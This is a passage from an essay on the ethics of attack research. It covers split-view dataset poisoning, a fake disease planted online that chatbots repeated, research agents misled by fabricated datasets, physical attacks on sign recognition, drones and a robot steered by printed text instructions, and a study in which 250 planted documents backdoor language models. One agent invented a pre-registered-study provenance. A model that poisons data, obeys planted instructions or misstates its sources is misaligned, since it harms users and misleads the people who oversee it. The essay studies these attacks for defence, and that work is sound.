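Users have a good reason to leave the checks off. Websites often resize and recompress their images, and a checksum rejects harmless changes along with malicious ones. Of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so requiring a match would remove about two thirds of the dataset. LAION-400M's maintainers made their checksums optional because, as Carlini and colleagues put it, many people "prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". A check that ignores small changes would keep most of the images, but an attacker could design a poisoned image to pass it.

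A checksum also guarantees only that an image has not changed since someone computed the checksum. Nobody had saved the original LAION-400M images, so the checksums presumably came from a later copy, which could already have included some replaced images.

For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order over a full day. They estimated that this would protect 89.5% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in that time. Neither measure would stop an edit that editors do not recognise as false, and small editions with few editors would remain more vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

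They had no comparable fix for Common Crawl, which has neither original copies to compare with nor editors to catch bad changes. One partial defense is to trust an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites, so an attacker would have to control many sites.

The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that the checks were missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that perfect defences are worth studying if hardly anyone uses them. The committee was right that the study did not discover a new kind of flaw, but the reply is convincing on the practical point, because a familiar flaw that nobody has fixed is just as dangerous for people who train on these datasets.

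### Whether the weakness remains

The prices and percentages describe the web of 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have changed since. LAION took down LAION-5B, which includes the three largest lists in the table, in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that in August 2024 LAION released a version without the links to that material, and that companies had trained commercial models on LAION-5B although its makers had intended it for research. When someone found their medical records among the images, a LAION author replied that the website hosting them was responsible. The same division of responsibility makes split-view poisoning possible, because the maintainers of a list do not control the content it links to.

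Three more datasets, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, were released without checksums after the first version of the paper. In 2025 the NSA and its partners described both attacks as "viable threats" and recommended much the same fixes as the paper, including checksums and random or delayed snapshots. They also advised maintainers to download their own images again periodically and look for changes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on detecting backdoors, calls poisoning of web-scale datasets "increasingly practical" and warns that developers may still download from expired domains without checking them. The NSA guidance and the TrojAI report largely repeat the 2023 findings, so they are evidence that experts still take the weakness seriously, but not new measurements of how common it is.

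An attacker might also poison training data by posting false text in public comments under web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They detected comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in saved copies of the pages and ran the copies through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. About 72% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives about 0.13% of all pages. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, so by this estimate comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia could.

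The estimate is probably somewhat high, because some sites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. It also depends on one developer's filters. But it suggests that developers who fixed both of the 2023 weaknesses would still have to worry about text posted by strangers.

### What the study could not prove

The researchers proved that an outsider could control part of each dataset by doing so themselves. They did not show that anyone else would have trained a harmful model as a result. Carlini slightly overstated the risk in his talk abstract when he wrote that he could have poisoned the training data of "anyone who has used LAION-400M" in the previous six months. Someone who used an older copy of the images was safe. Even people who downloaded a new copy might have filtered out the poisoned images or never trained a model on them.

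The Wikipedia estimate has a larger gap because public records show only the bad edits that somebody noticed and reversed. A well-disguised falsehood might last much longer, while a burst of suspicious edits might lead to a quick ban. Graf and colleagues point out that the researchers also did not check whether poisoned text would get through the filters that developers apply before training. They also write, incorrectly, that the 2023 study edited Wikipedia, when one of its main precautions was not to do so.

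A real attack could have answered some of these questions, but at an unacceptable risk. The researchers did not know who was downloading the images, so they could not have warned those people or asked them to delete the poisoned ones. A false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot would have been equally hard to retract. The researchers might never have learned which models were trained on the poisoned data, so the experiment could have done lasting damage without answering the main question.

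Restraint had little practical downside, since six datasets added checksums without waiting for proof that someone had poisoned a real model. Researchers can also gather some of the missing evidence without a live attack. Graf and colleagues' simulation measures how much planted text survives filtering, though it relies on tools from a dataset released after the 2023 study. Simulation cannot show how quickly Wikipedia's volunteers would catch a deliberately disguised edit. To learn that, researchers would have to test the editors themselves, and they would need the editors' consent for the same reasons that the Minnesota researchers needed consent from the kernel maintainers.

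## A fake disease planted on the web to test chatbots

In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, and several colleagues posted material on the public web about an eye condition they had invented, to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The condition, which they called bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Several chatbots repeated the material, and so did a medical journal. Carlini and colleagues, by contrast, would not put false material where strangers might rely on it.

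### How the disease spread

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from teaching. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, a Scientific American podcast interview, she told Rachel Feltman that few of her students understood where chatbots get their information. Most of the students were in medicine or psychology, so she chose a medical example that she could trace from its first mention.

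The team first published two posts on the blogging site Medium, then two fake papers on Preprints.org, where researchers post work that has not been peer reviewed. The papers' lead author, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, supposedly worked at Asteria Horizon University in Nova City, California. The author, the university and the city do not exist. Most people learned of the experiment two years later, from Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature, *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real*.

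| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 March 2024 | The team publishes the blog posts. |
| 13 April 2024 | Chatbots give their first recorded answers about bixonimania. |
| 15 April 2024 | The team submits the first preprint. |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint appears. |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint appears. |
| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal Cureus publishes a paper that mentions the disease as real. |
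| 30 March 2026 | Cureus retracts that paper. |
| 7 April 2026 | Nature reports the experiment. |
| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org takes down the preprints. |

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats some of the answers chatbots gave in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said blue light caused it, and ChatGPT helped users work out whether they had it. Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania by name, and naming the disease makes a false answer much easier to get.

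When Osmanovic Thunström gave a chatbot only symptoms, it first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. Ordinary patients could have had the same conversation, but most would probably have stopped earlier. The quoted answers are individual examples, so they don't show how often chatbots gave the false diagnosis.

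The Cureus paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), was a real study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with severe darkening averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing this result, the paper described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light. The fake disease seemed to support the study's own finding, which may be why nobody checked it.

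### Training data or retrieval?

Speaking to Feltman, Osmanovic Thunström attributed the result mainly to training data. She said that most language models learn from Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, and that they can present anything in the archive as information. She added that chatbots now take in information from the Internet in real time.

Retrieval contamination, the second explanation, is the more likely cause of the early answers. Chatbots were answering questions about bixonimania 29 days after the blog posts appeared, whereas developers usually stop collecting training data months before they release a model. Copilot could also search the web when it answered. The first answers came two days before the team submitted any preprint, so if planted text caused them, it came from the two blog posts.

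Some answers may also have had no source. A chatbot given an unfamiliar medical term may make up a plausible description. Copilot could have called the condition intriguing and rare without looking anything up. Gemini's answer was more specific, but some of the questions people asked the chatbots already mentioned blue light.

The best evidence that a chatbot used the planted material is an answer from Perplexity, a search-based chatbot. According to La Nación (2026), the answer included the claim that one in 90,000 people might be affected. The same figure appears in the abstract of the first preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024). Perplexity is very unlikely to have produced this figure by chance, so it must have come from the preprint or another page with the same number.

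Either explanation is possible for answers from 2025 onwards, because developers had time to train on the preprints by then. Researchers could separate the causes by asking the same questions with web search turned off and recording which pages each chatbot consulted. They could also ask about a second invented disease, never published anywhere, to see how often chatbots make up an answer unaided. Without such comparisons, the experiment shows that false text can reach users quickly but not how it reaches them.

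The difference matters for the ethics of the experiment as well as for defence. The team could not know whether developers would train models on its text, so it should have planned for that case, which is harder to undo.

The invented name also made the test easier for the team. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) point out in *Distributed Denial of Science* that planting fake papers works by using distinctive words that make them easy to find. In early 2024 a search for "bixonimania" could have found only the team's own material, with no genuine medical source to contradict it. A false claim about measles would have competed with thousands of accurate pages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots handle lies on familiar subjects.

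### The safeguards and where they failed

To reduce the risk of harm, Osmanovic Thunström's team consulted an ethics adviser and chose a mild condition. She told Feltman that the team had also talked to physicians and patients about how to limit any damage.

The main safeguard was to make the papers absurd. The fake eye disease has a name ending in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions, so no real eye disease would be called that. Izgubljenovic's surname comes from a word for "lost", and Osmanovic Thunström translates his full name as "the Lying Loser". The papers thank colleagues at Starfleet Academy, credit their funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery", and state that they are made up.

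Anyone who read either paper to the end would have known it was a joke. But the people most likely to act on the claim were those who asked a chatbot about their eyes, and they saw only a short, serious answer that left out clues such as the Starfleet professor.

The clues were also in the wrong places. In the first preprint, the statement that "this entire paper is made up" appears in the results, after several pages of ordinary scientific prose. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), mentions "made-up individuals" only in the body. Neither abstract has a warning, although hurried readers and search tools are most likely to use the abstract. The second abstract does contain two clues that a specialist could notice but a patient would not. It refers to skin types "Q and Z" on a scale that runs from one to six, and it gives blue light a range of wavelengths that runs from green to red.

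A plain warning in the first line of each abstract would have been safer and would not have spoiled the test. The team wanted to know whether chatbots would filter out obvious nonsense. If the chatbots had repeated the claim despite a prominent warning, that would have been stronger evidence that they do not.

Both papers include fictional ethics statements, which made them more believable. Both state that the participants, who were also fictional, gave informed consent. Both also refer to an institutional review board, and the second explicitly states that a board had approved the study.

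Choosing a mild disease reduced the risk less than it might seem, because its symptoms resemble those of real diseases. According to the first preprint, doctors often confuse bixonimania with conjunctivitis, and most patients recover after wearing glasses that filter blue light for two weeks. Someone with an eye infection who believed this might buy the glasses and wait. Most cases of conjunctivitis clear up anyway, but a few need prompt treatment. A made-up condition that shared no symptoms with a treatable one would have been a better choice.

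Osmanovic Thunström also underestimated how far the material would spread. She told Feltman that she had not expected the preprints to reach the chatbots, and had doubted that even the blog posts would, because she thought a filter would stop them. That was a reasonable guess in early 2024, but the experiment was worth doing only if the filters might fail, so its safeguards needed to work even if they did.

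### Criticism and the researcher's reply

No patient is known to have been harmed, but OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a database of AI failures, classes the episode as an incident that harmed consumers. The reason given is the risk that false medical information can cause anxiety or lead people to take the wrong action, and the entry identifies no one to whom this happened. An AI system wrote this reasoning, which is not an official OECD view. The entry blames the chatbots and notes that the researchers had designed the experiment to be low risk.

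Most other commentators were more interested in the chatbots and careless scientists than in the ethics of the experiment. Alex Ruani, who studies misinformation at University College London, called the episode "a master class on how mis- and disinformation operates", according to Smithsonian magazine. In an essay that Gavi republished as *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, two Cambridge social scientists used the episode to discuss why people trust the wrong sources, and raised no objection to the method. Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, did raise the ethical question of whether the researchers should leave the preprints online.

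The most serious objection is that the preprints stayed up for almost two years after the team had the answer to its original question. By mid-May 2024 it had seen several popular chatbots repeat the claim. While the preprints were still up, Banchhor and colleagues published a paper that cited them, and it was later retracted. They should have read what they cited. But the bad reference took up one sentence in a study of 250 patients who had agreed to take part, and withdrawing the preprints earlier might have prevented it.

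Without the delay, nobody would have learned that a joke disease could get into a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the citation there also made the disease look more real to chatbots. This is plausible, but showing it would have required comparing chatbots' answers from before and after the paper came out.

In the same interview she defended the experiment, saying the team had tried to make it "as ethical as possible", and warned that other people might already be planting false information maliciously. That warning is a good reason to study the weakness, but a weaker one for leaving false medical papers in public after the weakness is clear.

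Like the Linux maintainers, the people who received the false answers had not agreed to take part in an experiment. They were also harder to protect, because Osmanovic Thunström had no way of knowing who had asked a chatbot about sore eyes, whereas Wu and Lu knew which maintainers had received their patches and could write to them. Pablo Young, a physician in Argentina, told La Nación that in such cases the patient bears the risk while responsibility becomes diluted. He was criticising systems that don't check their information, but his point also applies to an experiment whose subjects nobody can identify.

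### What closed tests can find out

Other researchers have studied similar dangers without publishing anything false. Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University took their own copy of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and replaced a tiny part of it with medical misinformation. They then trained models on the altered copy and compared them with models trained on clean text. They reported the results in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025).

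Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training text was enough to make a model more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning. Unlike the bixonimania team, Alber and colleagues had clean models to compare with, so they could say that the poisoned text caused the increase in harmful answers.

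They also tested a defence that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Gyevnár and colleagues note that people build knowledge graphs from published literature, so claims from false papers can end up in the graph too. The Cureus paper shows how this might happen.

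The test could not show whether an attacker could get the text past any filters and into a commercial developer's training data, or whether patients would believe the answers. To test the filters, researchers would need either a live attack or the developer's cooperation, and cooperation would be much safer.

Gyevnár and colleagues studied false data that AI systems find by searching. They call this "indirect data poisoning", but it is a form of retrieval contamination. They altered copies of real datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination, police stops of Black drivers in Philadelphia, and the safety of self-driving cars. They then asked three AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, to research each subject. The requests did not mention any dataset.

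The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In just under half of all runs, the final report presented false findings with no caveat. The agents flagged a problem in only 6% of runs, and usually attributed it to honest error. In one run, an agent claimed that the false dataset came from a pre-registered study (one whose researchers publish their plan in advance), although nothing in the dataset suggested this. Some agents criticised the genuine data and accepted the fake data.

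A second set of 450 runs tested remedies. When the agents were told to behave like careful scientists, the attack still fully succeeded in 17% of runs. It never fully succeeded when they followed a more structured check, which involved looking for papers that used the data, comparing it with similar datasets and searching for statistical oddities. With this check, the agents still used the false data in 40% of runs, but always with a caveat or some sign of suspicion. A live experiment could hardly have tested so many combinations, and it would have required the team to leave the false data in public throughout.

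The researchers kept the false datasets away from other people by storing them in private repositories on four popular data-sharing sites, and used software to make the repositories look public to the agents. They have also put the datasets and the agents' reports behind a password. This was sensible, because some people would have welcomed fabricated evidence about immigration or policing and might have kept quoting it after a correction.

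The team used pseudonymous accounts, as Wu and Lu had, but this time no outsider could see the files or had to spend time on them. The sites' operators still hosted false data for people they could not identify, which the team could have avoided by asking the operators first.

There was also a small risk that the false data would leak, because the agents handling it had unrestricted Internet access. FORGE, another attack study from July 2026, removed this risk by working offline, and it also withheld its attack material. Working offline would have made the study by Gyevnár and colleagues somewhat less realistic, because an offline agent cannot search real data-sharing sites.

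Their test does not show whether a false dataset placed among public ones would attract attention over months, or whether other users would report it. It also ends when the agent finishes its report. A human scientist might then notice the error before publishing, or might miss it, as happened with the Cureus paper. Researchers could study this review step by giving volunteers such a report to check and explaining the deception at the end of the session.

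### What to ask before releasing false material

These cases suggest that a reviewer should first ask whether researchers can recall the material. Removing a preprint recalls it only partly. The server withdrew *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), citing "fabricated and non-authentic content", but still displays the title and the invented authors' names. The licence allowed anyone to copy and redistribute the paper, web archives hold copies, and developers may have trained models on it. Researchers can reduce the problem by using a website they control and setting a date to take it down. They should also stop once they have answered their original question, and should have to justify separately any extra time spent studying something else.

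The reviewer also needs to know who might act on the false claim, including people who will never see the original. For bixonimania, these were patients with sore eyes, doctors looking things up in a hurry, and scientists collecting references. More than 230 million people ask health questions each week, according to an OpenAI figure cited by La Nación, so even a rare wrong answer could reach someone. A team could first test whether chatbots pick up planted text at all by using a claim that nobody has a reason to act on, such as the history of an imaginary village. A medical test could still add something, because developers may treat health questions more carefully than others, but the team would have to explain why a closed test was not enough.

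Finally, the plan should specify who will be told afterwards and who will tell them. Researchers cannot contact unknown chatbot users, but they can tell the companies that run the chatbots and the people who run the server hosting the papers. They can also search regularly for new citations and write to the scientists responsible, ideally before their work is published and has to be retracted. Waiting for press coverage is a poor substitute for these steps. La Nación reports that Copilot's later answers described bixonimania as "not yet" a widely recognised diagnosis and that Perplexity called it an "emerging term", so a worried patient could still have believed the disease was real.

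## Testing attacks on road signs and cars

Some attack research involves machines, such as cars and drones, that could injure someone if a test goes wrong. Most researchers avoid this danger by testing software on its own, driving slowly or using simulators, but these precautions make it harder to know whether an attack would work in traffic.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In the best-known early study, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers looked like graffiti, but the researchers designed them to make image classifiers label it a speed limit sign. They also printed a full-size stop sign poster with fainter changes.

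The researchers attacked two classifiers they had built, one trained on American signs and the other mainly on German ones. They photographed the signs from 15 combinations of distance and angle. The American classifier misread the poster and one sticker design every time, and a second sticker design two thirds of the time. The German classifier misread its stickers in 80% of the photographs.

They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a smartphone fixed to the car, and ran the classifiers on every tenth frame of the video. The stickers worked in 84.8% of these frames on the American classifier and 87.5% on the German one.

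This test put hardly anyone at risk, because a person was driving and the phone only recorded video. But Eykholt and colleagues did not discuss ethics or say whether other drivers could have seen the altered sign.

The test was also easier than attacking a car. The researchers cropped each picture by hand to show the sign, whereas a car needs a detector to find the sign in a whole street scene. When they cropped less carefully, the classifiers gave the intended speed limit only 60% to 70% of the time, though they still failed to recognise the stop sign at least 90% of the time. Other researchers replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues had shared their data with these critics, and later extended the attack to one detector.

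### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes the first successful attack of this kind on a commercial sign recognition system. Researchers at the security company McAfee later put a small sticker on a 35 mph sign, and two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 and sped up by 50 mph, according to MIT Technology Review. These results did not establish how often such attacks work on cars in general.

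In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They tested three published ways of hiding a sign from a car, including Eykholt and colleagues' method. Because carmakers keep their software secret, the researchers designed each attack on two publicly available models and hoped it would also fool the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. They tried each combination three times.

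The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both of which involved hiding a stop sign from the same car, and failed every time in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors had tried them on unfamiliar models. Success meant only that the car did not display the stop sign to its driver. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a car would drive through a junction.

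The researchers attribute part of the difference to a feature they call spatial memorization. After being shown a sign for one second, three of the four cars remembered it until they had passed its location, even if the researchers then hid it for a minute. Such a car needs to detect a sign only once to remember it, so an attack that hides a real sign has to work throughout the approach, while an attack that makes the car detect a fake one has to work only once.

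The table shows how much this matters for the three attacks, which Wang and colleagues call RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' method), SIB and FTE. The last two columns come from a separate outdoor test in which the attacker knew the model.

| Attack | Inventors' success rate on unfamiliar models | Combinations that worked on commercial cars | Known model, ignoring memory | Known model, allowing for memory |
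|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the vulnerable car had it. The attacks probably also failed because a pattern designed for one model often doesn't work on another. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous, because they counted every car that five brands had sold but tested only one model from each of four brands.

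For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the empty roof of a car park and kept the patterns out of sight of public roads. They told all four manufacturers about the results and agreed not to reveal which car was which. The paper lists five models and says that four were tested. This anonymity protects the company with the vulnerable car, but that car's owners cannot tell that they are affected, and one company is under suspicion although nobody tested its car.

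### Drones and robots

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a paper for a security conference in February 2026, reports tests of an attack on drones that autonomously follow a person. The researchers printed a pattern on an umbrella that makes the drone mistake a small part of the umbrella for the person. The drone flies closer because its target now looks smaller.

The researchers flew three consumer drones ten times each. The umbrella drew a DJI Mini 4 Pro to within 9 metres, close enough to catch with a net gun, in six of its ten flights. A DJI Neo crashed in six flights and a HoverAir X1 in eight. These figures are rough because there were so few flights, and the team's other umbrellas did not fool these drones. But the tests show that an attack can work on products people can buy. The umbrella could help someone escape a stalker's drone, or help a criminal bring down a police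 drone.

Xie and colleagues told both manufacturers before publishing. Their ethics section covers this disclosure, the privacy of people in their videos, and a survey about whether the umbrella looked suspicious. It leaves out the most direct physical risk, which was to the person holding the umbrella when a drone flew into it. The drones were very light, so the risk was probably small, but the section should still have mentioned it.

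*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) avoided this risk by testing a small robotic vehicle with no people present. A general-purpose AI model controlled the vehicle using images from its camera. The researchers put up printed signs with instructions such as "Proceed onward". With one of OpenAI's GPT models in control, the attack succeeded in 88% of tests when the sign was on another vehicle and 92.5% when it stood separately, compared with an error rate of 4% without a sign. The rates for InternVL, an open model, were 54% and 42%, compared with 17% without a sign. In one case GPT's output mentioned a possible collision but still recommended moving forward because of the sign.

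The tests took place in university corridors, according to heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs*. Burbano and colleagues tested attacks on driving decisions using recorded street scenes and attacks on drones using simulators, so they did not show that a sign could misdirect a full-size car.

### What the safeguards give up

Testing attacks on private roads keeps other drivers out of danger. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests of a self-driving car on closed roads in an industrial park, with special permission. One person operated the car and another watched for pedestrians while holding a remote emergency brake. A third handled the attack equipment and kept its bright light out of pedestrians' eyes.

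Private sites usually lack normal traffic and often limit speed. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 30 mph it takes less than four. Wang and colleagues' slow approach gave each car more time to detect the sign, so attacks that hide signs might work somewhat better at normal speeds. A test track allows faster driving, but researchers may need a carmaker's help to use one. A carmaker supported the track tests for *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff* (2026), a study of faulty brake software. The researchers informed regulators and discussed only flaws that a recall had already addressed.

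Simulators remove the physical danger, and *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) used only simulation for that reason. Researchers can simulate high speeds, bad weather and crashes as often as they like. But a simulator may not reproduce a badly printed sticker, glare on a lens, or a feature that a carmaker has not made public, such as spatial memorization. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for tests on hardware. It cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but failed against a complete driving system.

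*Beyond Crash* (2026) tests attacks on miniature cars, with one car following another that displays attack patterns on a phone. The test involves a real camera and real movement, but the cars are much lighter and simpler than the vehicles people ride in.

Taking altered signs down after each test reduces realism very little, because the sign looks the same while it is up. Researchers can't then learn whether stickers survive rain or whether road workers notice them, but they could study weathering in a private yard, so there is no good reason to leave an altered sign on a street. Changing signs by hand also takes time. Wang and colleagues needed over two hours per car for three attempts at each combination, and with many more attempts the daylight would have changed too much for a fair comparison.

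Notifying manufacturers after a test does not change how realistic or safe the test was. It helps only if the manufacturers can tell whether their products are affected. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tested only open models, but shared its findings and a proposed defence with Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and OnSemi. Those companies would have to repeat the attack on their own systems to learn whether it works.

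### Who takes part in physical tests

Researchers can test an attack on a road sign without recruiting anyone, but they need people to test an attack that someone wears. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothes and glasses meant to hide people from cameras or face recognition. Six of the papers had 25 participants in total, and two of these papers had only one each. The number for the seventh is unknown. Many participants were the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Only one paper gave the participants' race.

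This is unfair to the people most likely to depend on such clothing. If a shirt hides a slim graduate student but not a heavier protester, the protester may not learn that it fails until the police arrive. Activists had already asked several of the reviewers about using these attacks in dangerous situations. Albert and colleagues want researchers to include people whom the authorities watch disproportionately, such as Black people, transgender people and sex workers, as well as people with different body shapes and disabilities.

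The same gap weakens the science, because a test on one person cannot show whether the result depends on that person's height, skin colour or way of wearing the shirt. Testing on digital pictures of many people does not solve the problem, because attacks that work on a screen often fail once printed.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval. Albert and colleagues say that American researchers are legally required to consult an IRB for human-subjects research, but the federal rule is narrower and applies to government-funded work. Authors may have obtained consent without mentioning it, but a student may find it hard to refuse a supervisor who needs someone to wear a hat fitted with infrared lights. The team behind one such hat kept its test small because the light might harm people. That is a good reason to recruit few volunteers, but claims based on such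 a small test should be modest.

Albert and colleagues recommend more varied participants, fuller descriptions of methods, and conference rules that make authors state the limits of their tests. They admit that inexperienced researchers could harm vulnerable volunteers, and that better attacks would also help people evade the police. Tests of attacks on a car's pedestrian detection need varied participants too. Researchers could film volunteers, including wheelchair users, away from moving traffic and run the car's software on the video later.

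### Do these papers alarm the public for nothing?

Critics can fairly complain that publicity about these attacks often leaves out how rarely they work. UC Irvine's (2025) press release about Wang and colleagues' study quotes one author saying that such flaws can become "a matter of life and death", and another saying that anyone with common software and a colour printer could make the stickers. The release does not mention that 28 of the 30 combinations failed. The Drive (2026) called Burbano and colleagues' attack "more alarming" than earlier ones, although no full-size car had obeyed a misleading sign.

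Eykholt and colleagues were more careful, stating that their attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars" (quoted in Morris, *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, 2017). Their lab, the Tech Policy Lab, said in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Modules* (2017) that the aim was to make future vehicles safer.

Some of the threats are also unrealistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks researchers to give at least one realistic situation in which someone would use the attack they study. Anyone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can cover it or knock it down, which would also endanger human drivers. A sticker that only machines misread is harder to notice, but few attackers would need that advantage.

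Defenders of this research reply that manufacturers test only for failures that someone has demonstrated. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary car hacking. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep while a reporter drove it at 70 mph on a highway in St. Louis. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Jeep hackers* (2015), some people called the demonstration needlessly reckless, but the two men said it was the only real way to bring about change. Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* recounts that carmakers had played down such threats for years. SecurityWeek reports that Fiat Chrysler released a software update days before the findings became public and recalled about 1.4 million vehicles afterwards.

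Publicity probably helped get the update into more cars, but a video from a test track could have shown the same loss of control without endangering drivers on a public highway who had not agreed to take part.

A demonstration does not always persuade a manufacturer either. Mobileye, which made the camera system in the two Teslas, responded to McAfee's test by suggesting a person might also read the altered sign as 85. It gave a similar answer when researchers projected fake road signs from a drone, according to Ars Technica's *Signs from above*. It also told Fortune (2020) that autonomous vehicles would use maps and other data as well as cameras. That plan is sensible for future cars but did not help owners whose cars relied on the camera.

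On balance, manufacturers' reluctance to act justifies testing attacks on real products, but not exaggerating the results. Wang and colleagues' failed attacks were at least as useful as their successful ones, because they showed which published claims did not apply to commercial cars. Albert and colleagues point out that unsuccessful attacks may be hard to publish, so readers who see only successes will overestimate the danger. Conferences could help by accepting well-designed studies in which most attacks fail, and universities should put the failure rate near the top of their press releases.

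## Publishing the finding that 250 documents can poison a model

In October 2025, researchers from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations reported that 250 planted documents could create a backdoor in language models of four sizes. Nobody else used the poisoned models, so the experiments themselves put no one at risk. The ethical question is whether the researchers should have published the result.

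### What the researchers tested

Earlier researchers had usually assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more text, so on this assumption they would be harder to poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text.

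The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it learns. They used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter at every size, and also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

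The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers chose this behaviour because it was a clear, measurable goal that they could test for without further training. The behaviour is fairly harmless, though Anthropic notes that someone could put the trigger on a website to stop models from reading the site properly.

The table shows the results for 250 documents and the standard amount of text. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled.

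| Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Share poisoned | Approximate rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the same 250 documents were enough to poison both. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. The minimum for this backdoor was therefore somewhere between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 should not be treated as an exact threshold.

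Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training. In one experiment, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another, a backdoor made a Llama model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. This behaviour was harmful, but an attacker would need access to a developer's fine-tuning data to plant it this way.

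### How far the result goes

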